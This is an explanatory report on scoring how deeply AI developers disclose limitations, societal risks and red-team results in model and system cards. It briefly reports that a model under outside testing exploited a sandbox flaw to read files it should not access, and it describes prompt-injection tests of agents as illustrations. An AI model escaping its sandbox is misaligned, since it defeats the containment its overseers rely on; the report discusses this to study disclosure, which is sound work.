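# Measuring how deeply AI developers disclose limitations, societal risks and adversarial testing in release documents

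## Release documents and the meaning of disclosure depth

A release document is any document that an AI developer publishes to describe a model at or near its release. It may be a launch post on the company's website, a technical report, or one of two formats specific to AI, the model card and the system card. A model card is a structured description of one model, and a system card also covers the product around the model, including its safeguards and safety tests. Developers use release documents to describe what a model can do, where it fails, what harm it might cause and what happened when testers attacked it. Researchers first scored these documents by checking whether each subject came up at all. More recently, they have graded disclosure depth, which is how much a reader can learn and check from the account.

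Few people outside a company can test its new model before launch, so outsiders base their decisions largely on what the company publishes. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the model card, names the card's intended readers: software developers who build on a model's output, organizations deciding whether to adopt it, policymakers who want to know how it fails, and people affected by it, who might use the card to pursue a remedy. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), from the software company Red Hat, describes a more specific use for business buyers. A bank that learns that a model has low accuracy on some topic can raise its estimate of the chance of an error there, then add a filter or have an employee check the output before anyone acts on it. If the developer has written only that the model "may make mistakes",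 the bank has to run its own tests or guess.

### From the model card to the system card

Around 2018, companies that sold classifiers for faces and online comments disclosed little or nothing about where the classifiers failed. The failures came to light when people harmed by them spoke up. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition did not detect her face. She and her collaborators then showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. To give buyers this kind of information beforehand, Mitchell and colleagues proposed a one- to two-page record with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They asked for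 results on each group and on combinations such as age and race, because an average can hide a high error rate in a small group. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, so many later works give that year.

Mitchell and colleagues let developers decide much of what to disclose in a model card. They did not claim that their sections were complete, they accepted that a company might be unable to describe its training data, and they did not ask anyone to reveal proprietary techniques. This discretion probably made model cards easier to adopt, but it also meant that two companies could both publish a "model card" and disclose very different amounts.

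"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gave two worked examples, a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments, each built for a single task. A model card suits a general-purpose chatbot less well, because the harm a chatbot can do depends on the filters, tools and permissions around it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare the model to an engine, which cannot move without the rest of the car. They credit Meta with formalizing the system card, on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact. Meta published 22 cards for the systems that rank posts and videos on Facebook and Instagram.

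OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, covers a coding agent. It describes training the model against harmful tasks and against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. It also describes two protections in the product, a sandbox that confines the agent and a setting that controls its network access. A description of the model alone could leave out these protections, even though they determine how much damage a hijacked agent can do.

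AI developers have not settled on one format for release documents, so a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", which Sidhpurwala and colleagues treat as system cards under another name, while Google issues model cards and separate safety reports. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards, addenda to system cards and a model card for an image classifier. Launch posts mix safety information with marketing. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has a section on safety and alignment alongside prices and the news that the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

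### What a frontier system card contains

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same trained model. Fable has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available to vetted individuals and organizations. A reader could not learn these differences from a card that described only the model.

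Anthropic reports tests in seven areas. About 49 pages cover alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend), 40 cover capabilities, 31 cover catastrophic risks under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and 27 cover the model's welfare. Cybersecurity takes up 14 pages, and the model's safety when it acts as an agent takes up 13. The remaining 18 cover harmful requests, child safety, mental health, and bias and integrity. About seven of those are on bias and integrity, with tests of political even-handedness, stereotyped answers and conduct around elections. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. It also links its outside testing to a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives regulators a reason to read the card.

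OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, is organized differently. It has separate headings for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), prompt injection, health and hallucinations, and 28 pages on "monitorability", which is roughly how well an overseer can follow what the model is doing from its reasoning. No heading in the first nine chapters mentions bias or fairness, although the subject may come up under another heading. Readers comparing the two cards therefore have to look for the same topic in different places.

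The text of a card can also change after release. On September 22, according to the Astra card's change log, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and corrected results on a health benchmark. A week later it added another appendix, on a new agent product. Such updates counter documentation drift, the gap that grows between a published document and its model as the developer updates the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, lists a change log first in its contents.

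### Limitations, societal risk and adversarial testing

In 2023, leading developers promised the White House that they would report on their models' limitations, societal risks and adversarial testing, among other subjects.

A limitation statement is a developer's account of where its model performs badly or should not be used. Mitchell and colleagues gave a simple example for a text classifier: "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where a token is a word or part of a word. In a more recent and less clear-cut example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, when asked factual questions without access to sources, declines to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

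Societal risk means possible harm to groups or to society, such as bias, loss of privacy or environmental damage. The standard example is a face detector that misses darker-skinned women more often than other people. A chatbot may have a political slant, which is why Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model with Claude Opus 5 on political prompts. Anthropic found the newer model slightly more even-handed.

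Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means trying to make a model fail or behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. For example, a tester might plant an instruction in a web page to forward the user's email, then count how often an AI agent follows it.

One finding can fall under more than one of these three categories. If a tester tricks a model into insulting an ethnic group, the developer learns about both the model's defenses and its bias, so scorers need a rule for where to count the finding. Much of a frontier model's card falls outside all three categories, including most of the 40 pages on capabilities in the Fable and Mythos card.

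### Four things that "transparency" can mean

People call a developer transparent for four different things: mentioning a subject, giving a result, explaining the method, and letting outsiders check the claim. The table illustrates each with the same invented test of an email agent.

| What the reader gets | Invented example | What the reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | "We tested the agent against prompt injection." | Whether the attacks worked |
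| Result | Attacks succeeded in 12 of 400 attempts. | Who attacked, how hard they tried and what counted as success |
| Method | Ten outside testers made 40 attempts each, with the product's filters on. An attempt succeeded if the agent sent out a private file. | Whether the figures are true |
| Verification | An independent laboratory gets the same model version and the same attacks, and repeats the test. | Whether the result holds for later versions |

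Bare mentions are common even in long documents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews frontier model cards, complained in his post *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google had named tests of Gemini 3 Pro without publishing the results. He found several instances of the same omission in Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5. Results can also appear far from the first mention of a topic. On page 11 of the Fable and Mythos card, Anthropic says that "output quality varies by language" but gives no figures there. Results on two multilingual benchmarks appear on page 200, so a scorer who stopped at the first passage would mark the developer too low.

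A result reported without its method can mislead. The 12 successes in 400 attempts are a rate of 3 percent, but an attacker who can try ten times, with an independent 3 percent chance each time, has about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. The reader needs to know whether the 3 percent refers to single attempts or to attackers who try repeatedly. The evaluation settings matter as well. OpenAI corrected its health results for Astra on September 22 because, as it explains, it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations, an error that readers could not have detected from the uncorrected number.

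The method should also include the rule for making a decision from the result. In a biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next risk threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed but asked what number would have triggered the threshold. Without that number, readers can't use the measurement to test Anthropic's conclusion.

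Verification is less common. In *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) looked at social media companies, which have published transparency reports since 2010. These companies rarely gave outsiders enough access to validate their figures, which could therefore be wrong. AI developers do somewhat better where they let outside groups test a model before launch. OpenAI's Astra card, for example, has sections on evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a safety organization.

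Disclosure depth covers the reporting of results and methods, but not mere mentions or verification. A mention takes the developer almost no effort, so it is weak evidence of openness. Verification depends on things outside the document, such as access to the model version and to the attacks, so a scorer with only the document cannot verify the claims. A developer could therefore earn full marks for detailed figures that are false, although the definition does reward claims stated precisely enough that someone with access could refute them. The definition does not require anyone to publish a working jailbreak. Developers can safely report the number of testers, their time, their access and the criterion for success.

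### Indicators, rubrics and scores

An indicator is one scoreable item with a stated condition for awarding points, for example "the developer gives a success rate for attacks". A rubric is the full set of indicators and the rules for scoring them. A composite score combines many indicators into one number using a set of weights. The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues build on, scored ten developers on 100 indicators using a 100-point scale, and they averaged 37. A composite is convenient but doesn't show where the points came from, so two developers with 37 points each might have earned them on almost entirely different indicators.

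Who writes the rubric affects what companies disclose. Bommasani and colleagues observe that social media companies long chose their own metrics and could report whatever flattered them. After the EU's Digital Services Act specified some of the items to report, X had to disclose how many moderators it had for each language. It had more than 2,000 for English and at most two for each of several other languages, including Dutch and Polish.

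First-party means produced by the model's developer, and third-party means produced by someone else. The labels apply separately to a test and to the account of it. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to access. That observation was third-party, but the severity rating ("low") and the published description were first-party because they came from Anthropic.

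Counting mentions can give shallow and detailed disclosures the same score. Under a rubric with two yes-or-no indicators, one for limitations and one for red teaming, the 14-page model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon earns two points out of two. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the card lists "general limitations of frontier models such as hallucinations", adds occasional slowdowns and timeouts, and reports that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds". The Fable and Mythos card, which includes figures and pages of attack results, also earns two. A graded scale, say from 0 to 3, can separate them. Google also published a 217-page safety report on Argon, and a scorer who includes it may give a higher score, but length does not guarantee depth. In that report, thezvi often found scores he could not interpret and comparisons with whichever older Gemini model made Argon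 look better.

Counts of mentions also stop distinguishing between large developers once they all have a paragraph on hallucinations, and a developer can keep its score by reprinting last year's paragraph. A two-page model card of the kind Mitchell and colleagues designed, with error rates for each group and a description of the test data, can cover bias in more depth than a chapter of assurances.

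## Choosing the releases and documents to score

The choice of developers, releases and documents can change the result as much as the rubric does. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked up 45 facts about each of 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or editing files with little human involvement. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. Overall, the team found no public information for 56 percent of these safety entries. The rate was 44 percent for chat assistants, 60 percent for agents that operate a web browser and 66 percent for agents that automate office work. A researcher who looked only at chat assistants would therefore have found the industry more open.

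### Which developers

Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidate agents and kept only those that were open to the public, could act with some independence and could handle many kinds of task. The agent or its developer also needed at least one sign of importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a valuation of $1 billion. Another researcher can rebuild the list from written thresholds like these. The thresholds also favor rich companies and consumer products, as the team acknowledges, so the findings may not hold for small developers.

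Selecting only developers that have published something is a worse rule because it removes those that would score zero. In the index, 15 of the 30 agents had documentation that referred to a safety framework such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and ten had no framework documentation. Dropping those ten would raise the share with a framework from 50 to 75 percent without any company disclosing more. A developer that meets the size threshold but publishes nothing should stay in the sample with a score of zero.

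Scorers who search only in English can give a developer a false zero by missing documents in other languages. Five of the agents came from companies incorporated in China, and the team found a safety framework for only one of them. Two native Chinese speakers checked that part of the search, including documents published only in Mandarin. Even so, the team warns that the companies may follow standards they haven't documented publicly.

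### Which releases

A large developer releases many models and updates and doesn't document them all in the same way. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed OpenAI's public record and found a research report for GPT-4 and a system card for GPT-4o. For GPT-4.1 they drew on a launch announcement and a model page, which lists details such as how much text the model can take in. OpenAI would probably score much lower on GPT-4.1 than on GPT-4o, so choosing which of them to score matters more than most choices about indicators.

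Scoring each company's best-documented release measures how much the company discloses at its most thorough, while scoring every release in a fixed period takes more work but measures what it usually discloses. Either is defensible if the scorer chooses the rule before reading the documents. The rule also has to cover documents shared between releases, since counting Anthropic's Fable and Mythos as two releases, for example, would give their one card double weight.

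### What the law requires developers to publish

Since January 1, 2026, California has required a "transparency report" for some AI releases. The law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), applies to "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The report is due before or at deployment of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

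The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its published safety framework. A system card or model card that contains this information satisfies the law.

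SB 53 requires little disclosure about limitations, societal risks or adversarial testing. The risk summaries it requires cover "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property, through weapons of mass destruction, crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without human oversight, or loss of control. A developer could comply without mentioning bias, privacy or hallucinations. It could also keep its risk summaries very short, because the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to a California State Assembly analysis. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redaction, so a scorer should record justified redactions separately from omissions.

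The law also lets developers decide which updates need a new report. It does not define "substantially modified" but requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide what qualifies. Two companies could therefore make similar updates, and only one might publish a new report.

New York's RAISE Act will require almost the same report as California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's list of contents nearly word for word and also lets a system card or model card serve as the report. According to a law firm summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules. The department could use that authority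 to require more detail than the statute does.

The European Union relies more on documents that the public may never see. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, developers commit to keeping documentation on each model up to date and giving the relevant parts to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the EU's AI Office. Developers of the most advanced models also commit to sending the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report must describe the model and how the developer assessed and reduced its systemic risks, but developers only have to publish summaries, and only "as necessary".

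A developer could therefore send regulators a thorough account of its red teaming and still get a low score for its public card. The underlying duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026, as the start of enforcement. As of April 2026, the European Commission listed Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

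### Which documents count

Scoring only the system card measures what that one document discloses, and would leave out Google's separate safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Scoring everything the developer has published would include that report, but it measures what a determined researcher can find.

Material also moves between documents. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked safety frameworks, the standing policies for how developers will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it moved commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document, and its announcement did not connect the two. Someone who read only the framework would have thought Anthropic had dropped the commitments. The safest course is to read the full set of documents and record which one supports each point, so that the scorer can also report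 a score for the card alone.

Researchers can gather this evidence by searching public sources or by asking developers to fill in a report. Staufer and colleagues relied mainly on searches of websites, product documentation, demos, papers and governance documents. They wrote "None found" when a search found nothing and "None" only when they had confirmed that nothing existed. The distinction matters because someone may have run a test without publishing it. Searches also miss documents in languages the researchers don't read.

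Asking developers to fill in a form can recover some of this. The Foundation Model Transparency Index asked developers for such reports in its 2024 edition, and the EU code comes with a Model Documentation Form. However, companies can ignore the request, and those with the least to show are probably the least inclined to answer. Staufer and colleagues sent companies their draft entries and allowed four weeks for corrections. Only 23 percent replied at all, and substantive replies covered just 4 of the 30 agents. The 2024 edition of the agent index had drawn more replies, which the team attributes to its inclusion of academic research groups.

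Awarding points for facts that a developer first reveals in a researcher's questionnaire creates a further problem if the aim is to measure release documents. Customers who read the card on launch day did not have those facts, and the score would partly measure how willing the company is to answer researchers. Readers may also be unable to check the exchange (Staufer and colleagues kept their correspondence with companies confidential). Developers' replies are more useful for finding public pages that the search missed. If a developer can point to a page that was online before the cut-off date, the scorer can award the point.

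### Cut-off dates and documentation drift

The agent index is a snapshot as of December 31, 2025. A single calendar date is simple, but it allows eleven months for addenda and corrections to a model released in January and only a few weeks for one released in December. A fixed interval after each release, say 30 days, gives every model the same amount of time. A short interval can miss corrections. OpenAI corrected the GPT-6 Astra card 19 days after publishing it, so a scorer using a one-week window would have graded the wrong figures.

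A cut-off date can't prevent documentation drift, because the developer can keep updating the model under the same name. A well-known case appears in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency*, an advocacy group's analysis of seven models from around January 2025. Anthropic had released an update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published much better benchmark results for it. The group complained that Anthropic gave no details about which changes to the model had produced the improvement. Many software developers called the new version "Claude 3.6" to avoid confusion.

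Americans for Responsible Innovation groups this with updates to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 as a pattern of "undocumented updates". "Undocumented" is too strong for the Claude case, since Anthropic did publish results. But two models now had the same name, and a limitation Anthropic had described for the first might not have applied to the second. In Tech Brew's *Report points to gaps in what tech companies share about AI models*, David Robusto, who wrote the analysis, gave some reasons why documentation stops matching the model: it takes time to write, models change quickly, and competitors might use the details to reverse-engineer a company's work. A scorer can at least record the exact model version each document describes, and mark the score as out of date when the developer replaces that version.

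### Detecting changes that nobody announced

Developers can also change a document without changing its name. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (September 2026) measured how often developers revise their safety frameworks without telling readers what changed. The study covers twelve developers and excludes system cards and model cards, so its rates don't carry over to release documents, but scorers can apply its method to them.

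Zhu collected the public versions of each framework from the developers' websites and the Internet Archive, and stored a hash of every file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character is edited. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it or its strength (from "must" to "may"). For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

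| Verdict | What the developer changed | What its account of the revision disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta's response to a "high" risk rating went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". | The change log gives both versions. |
| Partially announced | Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to at least every twelve. | The change log mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not the direction. |
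| Silent | OpenAI replaced a commitment to enable external research and government access with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. | None of the twelve items in the change log mentions it. |

Developers gave some account of eight of the twelve revisions. xAI made the other four and gave no account of them. The eight with an account contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. Zhu's lenient "silent revision rate" is 118 ÷ 392, or 30 percent. The strict rate also includes partially announced changes, which gives (118 + 134) ÷ 392, or 64 percent. On the strict count, developers left 70 percent of weakened commitments unidentified, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, because the people who write change logs may be keener to describe what they have added.

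These percentages are less precise than they look. Language models did much of the coding, Zhu designed the codebook and settled the disputes, and no other person coded the changes independently. Re-examining disputed cases lowered the lenient rate from 53 percent in an earlier round of coding to 30 percent. The strict rate changed less, from 67 to 64 percent, but it falls to 49 percent when counted by section instead of by commitment.

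The stored copies showed that developers had replaced nine files with changed text under the same version label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but Meta's changed which models its framework covered. The original file covered models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, and the replacement dropped the words "match or". Two people could each have held a version 1.1 with different rules about its scope. Anthropic's compliance framework has a change log describing four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from its portal, so outsiders can't check the log against them.

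If a scorer keeps only a link and the developer later edits the card, a reader may not find the passage that earned the points, and can't tell whether the scorer made a mistake or the developer changed the text. A dated copy, saved with its hash on the day of scoring, shows which happened. Staufer and colleagues archived every web source linked in their index, and Zhu advises scorers to name the version they scored and to score again after a revision. Scorers can't rely on developers to keep this record. Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a suggestion for legislation, would have companies keep old safety frameworks for at least five years, but it doesn't cover old system cards or require companies to keep the old frameworks public.

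### Model, product or company

A release document may describe a model, a product built on it or the policies of the company behind both. Staufer and colleagues counted only information specific to each agent and ignored what developers had published about the underlying model. Of the 1,350 entries in their index (30 agents with 45 each), they found no public information for 227. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a press release from February 2026, gives 198, and a few of its other counts also differ from the paper's. The team may have revised the data in between. The press release and the paper's main findings agree that only four agents had system cards of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One case study in the paper says two.)

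The choice of unit greatly changes the results for the same 30 agents. Half pass if the test is a reference to a safety framework, which is usually a company-wide policy, but only 13 percent pass if the test is a system card for the agent. A company-level score also hides differences between products. OpenAI, for example, had agent-specific cards for ChatGPT Agent and Codex but not for AgentKit, its tool for building agents.

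Scoring only the model would often credit a company with tests that another company ran on a different system, because almost all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Those tests can't cover the tools, memory and permissions that the agent's maker added. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carries out tasks and gives the user almost no opportunity to step in. The team found no safety evaluation and no third-party testing of Comet itself, and in 2025 security researchers showed that it was vulnerable to prompt injection. A customer could not have learned how Comet would handle such an attack from the underlying model's card, however thorough it was. HubSpot, whose Breeze agents run on OpenAI models, did report that an outside firm had tested the agents' security, but it did not publish the method or results.

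The new legal duties do not close most of this gap. SB 53 applies to companies that train frontier models, and the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of the most advanced models "and not AI systems". A company that builds an agent on someone else's model may not have to publish a release document under either. A scorer who wants to know what customers can learn should therefore score the product those customers use, and record any points from the underlying model's card in a separate column.

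## Turning a promise to report into items that can be scored

A scorer who has chosen the documents needs a list of things to look for in them, and can draw one from what the companies have promised. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The sixth commitment was to report publicly on their models.

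In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators and scored all 16 companies on them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The reasons they published for every score show how many decisions it takes to turn a promise into a checklist.

### What the companies promised

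The White House issued a short announcement and a three-page document with the full commitments, and the two differ on what companies would report publicly. ETO's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, in the AGORA archive, uses the announcement's wording, under which companies would report their systems' capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use, covering "both security risks and societal risks". The full document adds safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. A rubric based on the announcement would have had little basis for an indicator on red-team results.

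The commitments also covered only some models. In July 2023 they applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 listed among the examples. CNAS (2023), a think tank, pointed out that this left out every model no more capable than GPT-4. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. A small company that never caught up with GPT-4 would have owed no reports under the July wording, but under the September wording it owes one whenever it beats its own best model. Neither wording covers a cheaper, weaker version of a flagship model, even if far more people use it.

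On the day of the announcement, an Associated Press story on PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### Words that resist scoring

Two careful readers could agree on what the companies promised but disagree about whether a document fulfills it. The table lists four parts of the promise with the criteria Wang and colleagues wrote for them.

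| Wording of the promise | What a scorer has to decide | Criterion in the study |
|---|---|---|
| "significant limitations in performance that have implications for the domains of appropriate use" | How serious a weakness must be, and whether one is enough | The limitations are specific to the company's model and not general to AI. |
| "discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias" | Whether a sentence of concern is a discussion, and whether another risk can stand in for bias | The company describes the model's effects on societal risks, such as fairness and bias. |
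| "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment" | Whether "we found no serious problems" is a result, and which tests informed the launch | The company reports the results of such testing. |
| "the safety evaluations conducted", where it is responsible to publish them | Whether some evaluations are enough, and who judges what is responsible | The evaluations target severe risks such as weapons or child safety, and not only toxicity and bias. |

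"Significant" is probably the hardest of these words to score, because only the developer knows the full list of weaknesses. A company could disclose that its model writes poor poetry and omit that it invents legal citations, and a scorer with only the document could not tell. In its criterion, the team replaces the word with a test that a scorer can apply, which is whether the limitation is specific to this model. The standard paragraph about how all language models make mistakes fails that test.

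The criteria for societal risks and adversarial testing mostly repeat the promise, so the scorers had to decide case by case what counted as "discussion" or "results". The criterion for safety evaluations is narrower than the promise. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia each published safety evaluations but lost the point because none reported on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

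### How the study worked

Wang and colleagues split each commitment into two to seven indicators. Public reporting had the most, with seven: capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the team found public documentation sufficient to show it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. They chose yes/no items because narrow questions leave less to the scorer's judgment, though they concede that the format can lose information.

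The researchers accepted only material that the companies themselves had released, with a cut-off date of December 31, 2024. After collecting the main documents by hand, they queried Perplexity, an AI search service, about each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and read the pages it returned.

For most of the commitments, this evidence is ambiguous, because a company might guard its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) very well and publish nothing about it. But the companies also promised to report publicly, and a report that outsiders cannot find does not fulfill that promise. The study's method therefore suits this commitment better than the other seven.

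However, the evidence did not have to come from a release document. OpenAI earned the point for inappropriate uses with its usage policies, Palantir with its terms and conditions, and Scale AI with an acceptable use policy from 2022, the year before it signed. Fifteen of the 16 companies got this point, which may reflect little more than routine legal terms.

The team scored each company on one flagship model, but some of the evidence concerns other models. Google's flagship in the study is Gemini 1.0, although Google had released Gemini 1.5 earlier in 2024. For Google's two points on appropriate and inappropriate uses, the team cited documents for Gemma, a separate model family. Anthropic's flagship is the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its points for limitations and for both kinds of use come from the model card for Claude 3, an earlier generation. Several references have an access date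 of May 24, 2025, almost five months after the cut-off, so the pages may have changed in between.

Two members of the team scored every pair independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6 percent. They would have agreed on roughly half by guessing. The whole team discussed the other 117 pairs until it agreed on a score for each. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies publish. They refined the criteria during scoring in response to disagreements. To show whether the finished criteria resolve such disagreements, a second team would have to apply them to new documents.

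### Overall scores

Wang and colleagues also published a shorter conference version, which covers the same 16 companies but gives some different totals. The text of the full version gives Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI 83.3 percent each and Google 80 percent. The conference version gives Anthropic 80 percent, Google 76.7 percent and Microsoft 73.3 percent. The individual marks in the full version add up to the conference totals, so those totals are the ones to use.

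Amazon and Meta rank below these four at 66.7 percent each, followed by IBM (53.3), Nvidia and Salesforce (50 each), Cohere (43.3), and Adobe, Inflection, Scale AI and Stability AI (36.7 each). Palantir has 46.7 percent with three points for protecting model weights and 36.7 without them. The item-by-item record includes those points by default because, as far as the team knows, Palantir does not develop frontier models. The average is 52.3 percent in the full version, 53.3 in the body of the conference version and 54 in the conference version's abstract.

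Default points also raised other companies' totals. A company whose flagship model produces only text received all four points for watermarking and tracing audio and images by default. Apple, which does generate images, earned four points in total across all 30 indicators. Watermarking had the highest average score of the eight commitments, at 92 percent, and the security of model weights had the lowest, at 17 percent (23 percent with Palantir's default points).

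In the conference version, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, the high scores are weak evidence that the promise changed what companies published.

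### Scores for public reporting

Companies averaged 64 percent on public reporting, the second-highest figure after watermarking.

| Points out of 7 | Companies | Examples of missed items |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Anthropic | None |
| 6 | Amazon, Google, IBM, Nvidia | Google: adversarial testing. IBM and Nvidia: safety evaluations. |
| 5 | Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Cohere: safety evaluations and adversarial testing. Meta: societal risks and adversarial testing. Microsoft: safety evaluations and societal risks. OpenAI: limitations and appropriate uses. |
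| 4 | Salesforce, Stability AI | Both: safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing. |
| 3 | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI | Inflection: appropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing. Palantir and Scale AI: limitations, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing. |
| 1 | Apple | Everything except capabilities |

OpenAI has the highest overall score, but five companies scored higher on public reporting. The easiest items raise everyone's figures. All 16 companies described their model's capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to do, and all but Apple listed inappropriate uses. Without those two items, the average falls from 64 to 51 percent. Far fewer companies received credit for adversarial testing, with at least nine missing it.

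Some of these points look doubtful given the published reasons. Cohere earned the point for limitations by listing the languages its model supports, and Google earned it with a short section at the end of a technical report. OpenAI did not earn it, even though its system card for o1 described a number of safety challenges, because the team wanted a "comprehensive description" of limitations. The written criterion does not require one, and Cohere's list of languages would surely fail if it did. OpenAI therefore has a good case for a sixth point, which would put it level with Google.

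The reasons given for the societal risks scores have a similar problem. OpenAI got the point for assessing CBRN risks and effects on different industries and occupations. Meta's model card for Llama 3.3 also covered CBRN risks, along with cybersecurity and child safety, but Meta did not get the point because the card did not report on fairness and bias. OpenAI may have deserved its point for other parts of its card, but the reason given would not meet the standard applied to Meta.

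Apple's score depends on what counts as "results". The team recorded under safety evaluations that Apple had reported its model's response rate to adversarial prompts, and under adversarial testing that Apple had described its red-teaming methods without reporting the results. Another scorer could reasonably have counted the response rate as a result and given Apple a second point.

A company can also score well on reporting its tests and poorly on the testing itself, or the reverse. The first White House commitment, to carry out red-teaming, has three indicators of its own. IBM earned none of them because it gave no evidence that its volunteers had covered the required risks and no details of how an outside firm had worked. It still earned the reporting point because its technical report on Granite 3.0 included red-team results. Google earned two of the three indicators but missed the reporting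 point because it described three kinds of external testing without publishing any results from them. Using the reporting point as evidence of good testing would therefore rank IBM above Google, even though Google scored higher on red-teaming.

### The companies' own accounts, and the commitments since

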